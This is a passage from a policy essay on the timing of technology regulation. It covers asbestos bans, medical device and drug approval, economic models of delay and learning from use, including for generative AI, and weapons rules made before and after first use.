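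The court's treatment of products that nobody was making is better evidence for the baseline premise. It held that EPA could ban asbestos products no longer sold in the United States, as well as all future uses of asbestos, including in products not yet invented. The judges saw some merit in the objection that EPA could not work out the costs and benefits of banning an uninvented product, but they allowed the ban anyway. If a worthwhile use for a discontinued product turned up, they said, its maker could apply for a waiver. EPA had offered the same waiver to companies already selling products that had no substitute, but there the court refused to count it in the ban's favour, because the company would have to persuade EPA that it deserved one.

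The court later clarified that the test was whether anyone was making, importing or processing the product on 12 July 1989, the day EPA issued the rule. EPA had to justify banning a product that was in production that day, while the maker of a discontinued product had to justify bringing it back. Some of this difference is sensible, because banning a product that nobody makes does not put anyone out of work. EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices* lists the bans that survived, which cover flooring felt, rollboard, three kinds of paper and new uses of asbestos.

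EPA also made mistakes that would have weakened the rule whenever it was issued. It adopted a new way of estimating exposure after the public hearings had closed, and it declined to assess the cancer risks of likely substitutes. Still, the defeat led EPA to give up trying to ban chemicals under the act, and people came to believe the law had no practical force (Rothschild 2024).

The European Union also started regulating asbestos after it was in wide use, but largely banned it, as did a number of other countries. So a late start did not make a ban impossible. A ban was difficult in the United States because the law made EPA justify each departure from the existing market, and Congress could have written that law differently.

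### Asbestos after the 2016 reform

In 2016 Congress rewrote TSCA. Yen and Bowers (2021), in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, attribute this partly to long-standing concern that EPA lacked the power to obtain information and to regulate risky chemicals. The new law dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and required EPA to review existing chemicals, starting with those of highest priority.

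In March 2024 EPA used it to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. These were mainly diaphragms in chlorine plants, gaskets in chemical plants, and some brakes. Even this rule lets most chemical plants keep their installed gaskets until they wear out, and it does not cover the asbestos in older buildings.

The Trump administration told a court in June 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, but then dropped the plan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*. Industry groups had sued to weaken the ban, while a union and several health groups had sued to strengthen it. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had overturned the 1989 ban, dismissed all of these challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). It held that none of the challengers had properly shown that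 the rule injured them or their members, so it did not consider whether the rule was sound. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that the rule is the first asbestos ban under the act to survive a challenge in an appeals court.

The ban is in force, 47 years after EPA began work on one, but it is unclear whether similar rules will survive. In September 2026 another panel of the same court did consider the merits of an industry challenge to EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, and struck the rule down, as Bergeson reported in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride* (2026).

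### Medical devices and the 510(k) route

The grandfather clause for medical devices continued to matter even as people replaced the old products, because those products became the standard for new ones.

Until 1976, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally did not review medical devices before they went on sale. The Medical Device Amendments of that year divided devices into three classes by risk. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) describes the original plan, under which companies would need full FDA approval before selling a device in the highest-risk class.

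FDA had to classify the many devices that companies were already selling. Leaving these on the market while requiring full approval for every new device would have shielded the existing devices' makers from competition. Congress therefore created an easier route for new devices, named 510(k) after a section of the law. To use it, a company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technical features or different ones that raise no new kinds of safety question and leave it at least as safe and effective.

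The predicate can be a device sold before May 1976, or one that FDA has since cleared by the same route. Suppose a company sold a surgical implant in 1974 that FDA never reviewed. In 1985 FDA clears a rival's slightly different implant based on a comparison with the first. In 1998 a third company uses the 1985 implant as its predicate, and in 2010 a fourth uses the 1998 one. Each implant closely resembles the one before, but the last may be quite unlike the first, and possibly nobody ever ran a clinical trial on any of them.

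Once Congress had exempted the old devices, it was hard to justify asking much more of their competitors, so fairness to newcomers kept the old baseline in place. The Institute of Medicine found that Congress had meant the 510(k) process to be a temporary measure while the FDA classified existing devices, but it became a major part of the American system.

FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the route. The Institute found that an assessment of equivalence generally does not require evidence that a device is safe or effective. If the predicate was poor, the new device may be poor as well. The Institute's committee concluded that the route could not be turned into a reliable test of safety and effectiveness because it had no legal basis for being one. The committee wanted FDA to design a replacement that combined checks before sale with better monitoring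 afterwards, according to Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011).

FDA defended the programme by saying it aimed to provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness and to foster innovation. The Institute called these goals laudable but said they weren't the purposes Congress had written into the law. The stronger argument for the route is practical. Most devices that use it carry moderate risk, and many are small improvements on familiar products. Requiring full approval for each would delay those improvements and keep older models in use longer. The committee did not claim that the devices already cleared were generally unsafe, and FDA kept the route.

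A device cleared through 510(k) can still fail badly. DePuy's ASR hip implant, which had metal surfaces that rubbed against each other, reached American patients this way. The company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation within a few years, but a hip implant is hard to take back once a surgeon has put it in. This case does not show that most cleared devices are dangerous.

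### Testing the medicines already on sale

With medicines, Congress was stricter about products already on sale. A 1938 law had required companies to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress added that it must also work, and applied this test to drugs that FDA had approved since 1938. (Some drugs from before 1938 kept an exemption.)

About 4,000 of the drugs approved in those years were still on the market. FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to assess them. From 1966 to 1969, thirty panels of six experts reviewed the companies' evidence on about 3,400 formulations and 16,000 approved uses. Only 12 per cent of the drugs proved effective for everything their makers claimed, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. Nearly 40 per cent were not effective.

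The late rule removed many useless drugs and did not accept them just because they were already on the market. That is strong evidence against any version of the baseline premise that says late rules must go easy on existing products. Congress did have an advantage that EPA lacked with chemicals. FDA already had a file on each of these drugs from the earlier safety approval, and there were thousands of drugs, compared with tens of thousands of chemicals.

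Companies could keep selling an old drug while FDA reviewed it, whereas a new drug stayed off the market until its maker had shown that it worked. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) describes an FDA list from August 2006, 44 years after the law, with 17 items still pending. Even when officials apply the same standard to old and new products, the seller of an old one gains from every delay and so has good reason to ask for another hearing.

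### Thalidomide and the cost of waiting

Thalidomide shows what harm the opposite default can prevent. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Thousands of them had babies with missing or shortened limbs. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Under the 1938 law it could have gone ahead after 60 days if FDA had raised no objection, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, was still returning the application as incomplete when the link to birth defects became public in late 1961. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, though tablets the company had given American doctors for trials harmed a small number of children. The publicity helped to pass the 1962 law, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process* recounts.

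Kelsey first held up the drug because she thought the evidence of safety was thin, not because she foresaw the birth defects. Later she also worried about British reports of nerve damage in patients. Her case suggests that an early rule can prevent a harm nobody has predicted, if the company must supply convincing evidence and the reviewer can refuse to proceed without it. The 1976 chemicals law also gave officials time to review chemicals before sale, but did not give them that evidence.

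The safety rule was in place before thalidomide arrived, but it came late for medicines as a whole. Congress passed it after a poisonous liquid medicine killed about a hundred Americans in 1937. Product regulation often develops this way, with a disaster involving one product leading to a rule that is in place before the next product arrives.

Such a rule also holds back useful products. The best-known attempt to measure that loss is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which studied the 1962 requirement that drugs be effective. Companies introduced an average of about 42 drugs with new active ingredients each year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman found that patients lost much more by not having effective new drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He estimated that the law's net effect was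 equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all of Americans' spending on drugs.

One reply is that the law did not cause all of the decline. Drug research was becoming harder everywhere, and the thalidomide disaster would have made companies more careful even without the law. Economists later tested this by comparing the United States with Britain, where companies drew on the same science under different rules. Research productivity fell in both countries but fell further in the United States, which suggests that regulation caused only part of the decline.

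Valuing a drug is also difficult. Peltzman used consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay, and supplemented it with expert ratings of drugs. But willingness to pay is a good guide to a drug's value only if doctors and patients can tell whether the drug works. The review of older medicines gives reason to doubt that they could, since doctors had been prescribing many ineffective drugs for years. If people often misjudge drugs, sales figures will understate the value of testing for effectiveness.

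Later evidence gives Peltzman some support. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits, which implies that the usual delay would have done great harm. Making it easier to sell generic drugs after 2017 also helped consumers by lowering prices, even after allowing for some lost innovation. These results show that the length of a review matters a good deal, and that the right length depends on how much harm people suffer while they wait. They don't show that the FDA should stop checking whether drugs work, since the vaccines went through large trials before approval.

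Policymakers gave early studies of this kind an "exceedingly chilly" reception, according to a 1977 essay published by the Cato Institute. One likely reason is that pre-market review also has a baseline, the world without the new product. When an approved drug injures someone, the family can blame the company and the official who approved it, but few people think to blame the delay when someone dies of an illness that a delayed drug would have cured.

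## Whether it pays to wait and learn from use

While a product is held back for review, users lose whatever they would have gained from it. The delay is worthwhile only if officials learn something that changes their decision, and only if they could not have learned it with as little loss by letting people use the product and withdrawing it when something went wrong. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s. Their work offers a more exact version of the foresight premise, the claim that governors know enough before deployment to write useful rules.

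*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in future. A government that leaves the land alone can still build on it later, but it cannot bring the wilderness back after building. Waiting therefore has extra value, because the government can use what it learns in the meantime. Economists call this option value or, more strictly, quasi-option value. The OECD names three conditions for it: uncertainty, a step that people cannot undo, and a chance to learn more by waiting.

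Option value is a reason to wait, but not always a sufficient one. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) defended the idea against critics who had confused it with the overall advantage of preserving land rather than building on it. They explained that option value is never negative, but that building at once can still be right if waiting would sacrifice larger benefits.

### A two-period example

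Suppose a new product would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it would also do harm of 40 in each period of use. One period of use will reveal whether it is harmful.

If the company releases the product now, the first period is worth 10 minus 20 per cent of 40, which is 2. In the second period there is an 80 per cent chance that the product is harmless and brings 10, which adds 8 to the expected total. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful. If the government can then withdraw it, the second period is worth nothing. If not, the second period is worth 10 minus 40, or −30, and 20 per cent of that is −6. If s is the chance that the government can withdraw a harmful product, releasing now is worth 2 + 8 − 6(1 − s), or 4 + 6s.

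The company could instead spend the first period testing, which brings no benefits in that period. If the product is harmful, the tests reveal the harm with probability t. The company releases the product in the second period unless the tests find harm, so waiting is worth 8 − 6(1 − t), or 2 + 6t, where 6t is the option value.

Waiting is better when 2 + 6t is greater than 4 + 6s, that is, when t exceeds s by more than one third.

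| Chance of withdrawing a harmful product (s) | Value of releasing now | Waiting is better if tests catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | more than 33% of harmful products |
| 25% | 5.5 | more than 58% |
| 50% | 7 | more than 83% |
| 75% | 8.5 | no test is good enough |
| 100% | 10 | no test is good enough |

An early rule needs less foresight when mistakes would be harder to correct later. A test that misses six in ten harmful products is still worth the delay if nobody can withdraw a product once it is in use, but even a perfect test may not be worth it if the government probably can.

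How long people use the product also matters. Suppose nobody can withdraw it and people will use it for ten more periods after the first, instead of one. Testing for a single period still means a loss of 2, but a mistake now lasts ten times as long, so waiting is worthwhile if the tests catch just one harmful product in thirty.

The example assumes that people can name the possible harm and assign it a probability, which Collingridge thought impossible for a really new technology.

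### When knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a technology such as generative AI that could spread through the whole economy. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors using it cannot switch back to the old one. The damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, because a system that writes better prose also writes better disinformation.

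Any disaster would arrive at a random time, so each year without one makes people more confident that none will come. A sector should adopt the new technology once the gain from using it this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. This loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the size of the lasting damage. At first, the new technology is hardly better than the old one, so the gain is small, and the fear of disaster is greatest. The sectors where misuse would do the least damage should therefore adopt it first, and the others should follow as the gain grows and the fear fades.

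Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a new technology that has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which takes 20 years on average to arrive if it is coming. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The chance of disaster falls slowly, to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and about 3 per cent after 40. Adoption should take about 40 years to complete if the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8 per cent.

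There are two reasons to adopt a better technology more slowly, though this seems odd. First, the damage from a disaster grows along with the technology, so being stuck with it is worse when growth is faster. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years at the start loses little of the total.

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the chosen numbers. Acemoglu and Lensman discount future costs and benefits by 4 per cent a year. At that rate, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of about 71. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the present value is 500, because growth almost cancels the discounting. The result also holds only if the damage is larger than what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, gradual adoption is still best, but faster growth is a reason to speed it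 up.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, social media platforms might profit from pervasive disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, and so be among the first to use the technology when they should be among the last. A uniform tax would slow everyone down without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest that governments could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Regulators would need to know roughly where misuse would do the most damage, but not what form it would take or whether it would happen at all. This requires much less foresight than critics of prediction in Collingridge's tradition usually have in mind.

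### When knowledge comes only with use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does, so a technology that nobody has tried becomes more trusted every year. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But they accept that early use might teach more, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

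In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) gets different results by assuming instead that society discovers AI's harms only by using it. His model has two periods, like the example above, but the government chooses what share of the economy uses AI in the first. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals that share, so society learns nothing if no one uses AI.

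If the government can fully withdraw AI later, it should release AI either everywhere or nowhere, and the chance to learn strengthens the case for release. Release can be worthwhile even when the expected harm in the first period exceeds the expected benefit. Suppose the possible harm in the example is 55 instead of 40. The first period then has an expected loss of 1, but there is an 80 per cent chance of learning that the product is safe and gaining 10 in the second period, so the expected value of release is 7 overall.

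Learning from use has a limit, because withdrawing a product does not repair the harm it has already done. Withdrawing thalidomide, for example, did not help the children it had already injured. If one period of use could do harm of 200, releasing the product is worth −22 even when the government is certain to withdraw it in time.

If nobody can reverse adoption, a partial release is often best. With the original numbers, Gans's model implies releasing the product to two thirds of its potential users, which is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for releasing it to everyone and 2 for releasing it to no one. Holding back a third of users limits the damage if the product proves harmful, while use by the other two thirds gives a good chance of finding that out. With a possible harm of 55, the best share is still about 44 per cent. According to Gans, irreversibility makes an optimistic government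 more cautious, but the chance to learn can make a pessimistic one more willing to release.

### Where knowledge about harm comes from

The two models differ mainly in whether people can learn of a harm without using the technology. Fisher and Hanemann drew this distinction in 1985, calling learning without use "independent" and learning through use "dependent". An oil company off the California coast can find out only by drilling whether there is enough oil to sell. But the environmental costs of a development usually become clearer through separate research, such as biologists' studies of the plants on the site. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning often described environmental decisions better, and that each case needed its own evidence.

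They also asked how much development it takes to learn something. A company may learn nearly as much from a few exploratory wells as from developing a whole oil field. In Gans's model, by contrast, each additional user adds equally to the chance of discovering harm, which favours large releases. Suppose instead that, in the two-period example, releasing the product to 5 per cent of users was certain to reveal the harm, but nobody could withdraw it from them afterwards. Releasing it to those users first is then worth 7.8, nearly twice as much as releasing it to everyone. Learning from use is often an argument for a trial, which a regulator can require in advance.

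Small trials and laboratory tests predict some harms better than others. Gans notes that drugs and buildings suit advance testing because they behave much the same in a test as in ordinary use. Tests are less reliable when the harm depends on how people adapt. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless at first but change people's behaviour once it is widely used. Tests can also miss benefits that take years to appear. A short trial of generative AI in schools might show that it makes assessment harder and students less motivated, but not how much students gain from several years of personal tuition. How much regulators can foresee about AI therefore depends on the harm and on how well tests before release predict what a system does in use.

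Thalidomide is an awkward case for both the model in which knowledge comes with time and the model in which it comes with use. American regulators avoided a disaster by waiting, but they learned about the birth defects from the drug's use in other countries. If every country had waited, the tests of the day might well have missed the danger. Gans points out that countries can learn from one another's AI policies in the same way, which tempts each of them to leave the experiment to others.

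### Liability or a ban

Governments can also let companies release a product and make them pay for any harm it does. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares this liability with a tax, a ban on using a technology and a ban on further research into it. In the model, two technologies compete, and either may prove harmful. Scientists choose which to improve, and people discover harm only through use.

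Suppose the first version of one technology brings benefits of 10 and turns out to do harm of 15, while an improved version would bring 20 and do the same harm. The first version does more harm than good, but the improved one would be worth having. In this situation Gans ranks the four policies as follows:

- A ban on research is the worst, because people go on using the harmful first version and nobody improves it.
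- A ban on use stops the harm, but scientists then have no reason to develop the improved version.
- A tax equal to the harm drives out the first version and lets the improved one in.
- Liability does the same, and also makes users of the rival technology allow for the chance that it will prove harmful too.

Liability is best or tied for best because the payment adjusts to what happens. A tax would do equally well if officials could set it after seeing the results of research.

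The ranking depends on the size of the harm. If even the improved version would do more harm than good, the case for a ban becomes stronger. Liability works less well when the harm is more than the company could pay for, since a company that would go bankrupt either way has little reason to prevent the additional harm.

This is weaker evidence against early rules than it may seem. Gans calls the bans and the tax *ex ante*, but in his comparison the government imposes them after a first round of use has already revealed the harm, so they are early only relative to the next round. Companies in the model can also switch freely from one technology to the other, although Gans begins with technologies that societies found very hard to switch away from, such as the petrol car and the light-water nuclear reactor. The comparison therefore covers several late responses where neither technology is entrenched,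 and omits rules written before anyone used either one.

### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

Most regulators can both test a product before release and monitor it afterwards. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models a company that can pay for tests before release and keeps receiving evidence afterwards. The decisions that matter are when to give up on a product during testing, when to release it, and when to withdraw it. Without regulation the company would release the product at once and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product is harmful or not.

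A government can require approval before a product is released, order its withdrawal afterwards, or make the company liable for harm. The last two also affect how much the company tests before release. Liability reduces what the company expects to earn from the product, so it has less reason to spend money on testing. The threat of withdrawal may lead the company to test for longer if testing is cheap, because a stronger product is likely to stay on the market longer.

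The best combination depends on how much good the product does for people other than its maker. If it does little, Henry and colleagues would set the approval and withdrawal standards that a government would choose if it also controlled the testing, and use liability to stop companies from testing doubtful products for too long in the hope of a lucky result. If it does a great deal of good that the company cannot charge for, the company may give up too soon, so the government should drop liability and make both standards more lenient. COVID-19 vaccines fit this description because they protected the wider economy as well as the people who took them. Several governments did promise to protect the vaccines' makers from lawsuits.

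Existing practice roughly follows this pattern. Ordinary consumer products need little approval, but their makers face lawsuits if the products injure people. New drugs go through long trials, but liability is rarer. Aircraft are in between. A drug takes about twelve years on average to go from first laboratory tests to approval, while American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests. Henry and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the greater threat of liability in aviation. But two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, before regulators around the world grounded the model. In the terms of the example, the chance of withdrawal was close to 100 per cent, because an airline cannot fly without permission, but the harm in the first period was still severe.

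Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, examine decisions whose effects become clear only afterwards and are costly to undo, as when two companies merge. They find that under some conditions a regulator should promise in advance not to review the decision again.

The models discussed so far treat the quality of the evidence as given, or leave the testing to the company. In practice, a company can choose whether to look for harm, and regulators can look too. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) model a company that must divide its resources between developing a product and investigating its dangers. The regulator can investigate only once the product is on sale. It can fine the company if it proves harm, and may also have the power to impose a precautionary ban, meaning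 a ban without proof of harm.

They find that rules that lead the regulator to make good decisions give the company no reason to investigate. If the expected harm is fairly small, the regulator will allow a product whose dangers are unknown, so finding evidence of harm can only bring the company a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator will ban the product unless someone shows that the harm is tolerable. The company might then want to provide that evidence, but the fines that make the regulator behave efficiently in this case also take all the profit.

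A government that wants companies to investigate must therefore accept some bad decisions by the regulator. It can allow precautionary bans while keeping fines low enough for an honest company to make money. In one numerical example, the product is worth 2 to society. When the expected harm is about 1.5 or less, distorting the regulator's decisions to make the company investigate is not justified. At about 1.65 and above it is justified, and the company then spends around 40 per cent of its resources on looking for harm. When the expected harm is about 1.65, the government is threatening to ban a product that would probably do more good than harm, to find out more about it.

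How much people know before deployment depends partly on the rules, because a company that must show its product is safe has a reason to find out whether it is. The 1962 drug law had this effect, and the 1976 chemicals law mostly did not. Figueroa and colleagues warn that the incentive can be too strong. A company that cannot sell a product without proof of safety may spend more on investigation than the knowledge is worth, and may be less likely to develop the product at all.

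### The politics of withdrawal

In these models, a government that discovers a harm usually acts on it if the technology allows, but real governments may not. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a fixed chance of being unable to switch back, regardless of how many other sectors have adopted the technology, and they don't model the cause. Neither does Gans, who mentions in his paper on the direction of innovation that policymakers may be unable to give up a technology they know is harmful, but leaves the problem for later research. Figueroa and colleagues include a chance that political and legal obstacles will defeat a precautionary ban, but that chance does not rise as the product gains users.

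Uber's defeat of the New York mayor's plan in 2015 suggests that waiting to learn from use has a drawback, because the city had become less able to correct a mistake as more people used the service.

Leaving out the government's willingness to order a withdrawal can reverse the answer. If engineers estimate a 90 per cent chance that they could withdraw the product in the two-period example, releasing it now is worth 9.4, and no test could justify waiting. But if the government would order a withdrawal only four times in ten once the product has customers, the chance that a harmful product comes off the market falls to 36 per cent. Releasing it now is then worth about 6.2, and waiting is better if tests catch more than about 69 per cent of harmful products.

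Politics can also distort the tests. A company that has spent heavily on an unreleased product will press for a short review, while the makers of the product it would replace may press for an indefinite one. The pressure is probably greater after release, when users know what they would lose. A staged release therefore has a political advantage over a full one that these models leave out. If the trial reveals a serious harm, few people will depend on the product yet.

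## Weapons rules made before, during and after first use

Weapons law is a hard test of the premise that early rules keep their force when the capability arrives, because a government at war has an obvious reason to break a rule that denies it a useful weapon. It is also one of the few fields in which states have written rules for things nobody had yet used.

Percy and Renic divide weapons rules into those made before, during and after first use. In 2025 they published a study of rules made before first use. They found few cases and picked three that differ in period, type of weapon and apparent success: explosive bullets, bombing from the air and blinding lasers. They count a rule as early if the weapon does not exist yet or if armies have not used it extensively, so some of these weapons already existed when the rules were made.

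### Three early rules

Explosive bullets were first designed to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 designers had made versions that also went off on softer targets, including the human body, where they caused terrible wounds. Russia offered to give them up if others did, and in 1868 a conference in St Petersburg banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Nineteen states joined, all European. The ban applied only to wars between them, because Britain had insisted on a clause that left it free to use the bullets in its colonies.

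Percy and Renic find that this ban has gone mostly unchallenged. That is fair for bullets fired at people, but states have not kept to the weight limit. In 1916 British pilots fired explosive bullets at German airships, and draft rules of 1923 accepted such ammunition in air combat. Air forces now routinely use cannon shells far lighter than 400 grams. Armies followed the ban when they gave up little by doing so, but it stopped holding in air combat because aircraft made small explosive shells valuable.

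In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons. The ban ran for only five years, because delegates expected that steerable balloons would soon allow better aim. At the next conference, in 1907, France, Germany and Italy opposed a renewal. All three had made progress with aircraft and thought bombing would favour them. Britain, which had refused to ratify the first ban, now supported a second one because aircraft threatened its naval supremacy. Too few of the major powers ratified the renewal for it to matter. States did extend an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover attack "by whatever means".

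In November 1911, an Italian pilot in Libya carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane. By then the ban on aerial bombing had lapsed for most of the powers that would fight the First World War. The belief that aircraft would soon be useful was enough to end it, before anyone had invested in bomber fleets or built a strategy around them.

The ban also had a time limit, which Collingridge and Parson might have liked because it let governments reconsider once they knew more. By the time governments did reconsider, they had learned that they wanted the weapon.

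The ban on blinding lasers is the clearest success. By the 1990s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and it seemed possible to build ones that would blind enemy soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland had proposed a ban in 1986, and the Red Cross campaigned for it. In 1995 the US Defense Department reversed its position and cancelled its research programme. Later that year states added a ban to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of why some weapons agreements succeed and others fail, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) cite the ban as a case where arms control has worked remarkably well.

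The laser ban required armies to give up little, however. It covers lasers designed to blind people permanently but not accidental blinding by lasers with other purposes, so armies kept their range-finders and targeting equipment. The United States wanted this exception.

### Campaigning without victims

Campaigns against a weapon usually depend on public outrage, which Percy and Renic call "shock". Reports of what a weapon does to people draw attention to it and make it awkward for governments to defend. Before first use there are no such reports, so a government that wants the weapon can dismiss the danger as hypothetical. In 1899 Alfred Mahan, an American naval officer, opposed a ban on gas shells partly because nobody had yet developed such a shell, so nobody could prove it was inhumane.

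The campaign against blinding lasers had the same difficulty. Most governments thought the weapon was science fiction, and many of the rest were indifferent. Campaigners therefore argued by analogy. In 1994 the Red Cross published a pamphlet whose title paired gas in 1918 with lasers in the 1990s, to remind readers that gas had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Campaigners also appealed to the older legal principle that weapons must not cause unnecessary suffering, and pointed out that many countries still executed criminals but none still blinded them.

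In early 1995 arms sellers advertised two laser weapons that soldiers could use against people. This helped campaigners, because officials who had expected such weapons only in the distant future, if ever, began to take the subject seriously. That fits Renic's view that campaigners do best when a weapon seems imminent. The advertisements also meant that governments, unlike the delegates of 1899, had a reasonable idea of what they were giving up.

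Outrage alone may not be enough to get a weapon restricted. German and Italian aircraft bombed the Basque town of Guernica in 1937, and the attack horrified people in many countries, but no effective restriction followed. Percy and Renic attribute this to the settings in which bombing developed. European governments had used it to suppress colonial revolts, and then in wars they believed were for survival. In both settings, they felt able to override the moral objections.

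### Whether failed rules help later ones

Percy and Renic think people should judge an early rule both by whether it restrained the weapon and by how later lawmakers used it. They argue that even a failed rule supplies legal language and expectations for the next attempt.

Their best evidence is the expanding bullet. In the 1890s British soldiers complained that their new rifle made small wounds that did not stop an attacker, so a factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making bullets that spread on impact. Britain argued that the 1868 declaration did not apply because the bullets did not explode. Critics in Parliament replied that the bullets broke the spirit of the declaration, and the government found this argument much harder to answer. The 1899 conference banned expanding bullets in language close to that of 1868, and Britain accepted the ban in 1907. Lawyers for the US military still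 review every new bullet against principles first set out in the 1868 declaration.

This shows how an early rule can affect a weapon that its wording did not cover. The second ban was also made during first use, since one country had adopted the bullet and others had not. That helped the ban pass, because other governments expected it to hurt mainly the British.

The bombing of cities is a harder case for the argument. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany promised President Roosevelt that they would not bomb civilians. German aircraft were already hitting Polish cities, and Britain abandoned most of its restrictions over the next few years. Bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in Germany and Japan, including about 100,000 in a single raid on Tokyo in March 1945. States did not agree on a full set of binding rules for air attacks on land targets until 78 years after the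 balloon ban, in 1977.

Percy and Renic accept that the early rules fell tragically short, but say that the rules kept later law possible. When France bombed German factories in 1915, it felt obliged to explain that the factories made poison gas. The League of Nations cited the draft rules of 1923, which no government had adopted, when it condemned air raids in Spain and China. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated the same draft as customary law in a case about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

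These examples show that the early rules affected how governments and judges talked about bombing. They are weaker evidence that the 1977 rules depended on those early rules. The destruction of cities was reason enough for new law, and its drafters could have started from the general duty to spare civilians, which is older than the aeroplane. The argument for early rules is also hard to test. If an early rule that works counts as a success, and one that fails counts as groundwork for a later success, almost no outcome could count against making rules early. A test would have to compare whether weapons with a failed early rule got effective rules sooner than similar weapons without one, and three cases are too few for that.

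Even if Percy and Renic are right, the benefit they describe is different from a rule lasting. The balloon ban may have contributed to the law of 1977, but it did not protect the people of Hamburg or Tokyo from bombing.

### Rules made after wide use

Poison gas also had an early rule. In 1899 most of the major powers agreed not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which the agreement did not cover. Within a few years both sides were firing millions of gas shells.

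Governments tried again in 1925, with a protocol that banned the use of gas in war but not its manufacture. Italy broke it in Ethiopia, and Japan used gas in China. But in Europe, the armies of the Second World War kept large stocks of gas and did not use them in battle. This case fits well with Scharre and Lamberth's argument that during war, fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies more than international disapproval does.

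The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further. It bans making and keeping the weapons as well as using them, and inspectors check that members comply. By 2025 it had 193 members. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared. Some members have seriously violated the treaty, most notably Syria, which investigators found had used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Even so, this late rule led governments to destroy stockpiles they already owned.

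Landmines were also in wide use, with tens of millions in the ground, when campaigners began to press for a ban in the early 1990s. The campaigners could point to many victims, many of them farmers and children who had lost limbs years after a war ended. The CCW's members tightened its rules on mines in 1996 but would not ban them. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate separately, and in December 1997 more than 120 of them signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Its members have since destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, but rose above 6,000 in 2024. Myanmar, which had the most casualties that year, never joined the treaty, and neither did the United States, Russia or China.

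Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, followed a similar course. The CCW's members failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, so Norway started separate talks, and willing states adopted a ban in 2008. By the end of 2023 the ban's members had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions, but the biggest users had not joined. The ban also exempts some guided designs with only a few submunitions, which several European armies already had or had ordered. The exemption looks like a concession to existing products, though these designs should also leave fewer unexploded bombs behind.

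The two treaties began losing members in 2025. In March of that year Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions ban. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026, after which it had about 160 members. All five states border Russia and cited the threat from it. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the mine ban, though the treaty does not provide for suspension, and a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

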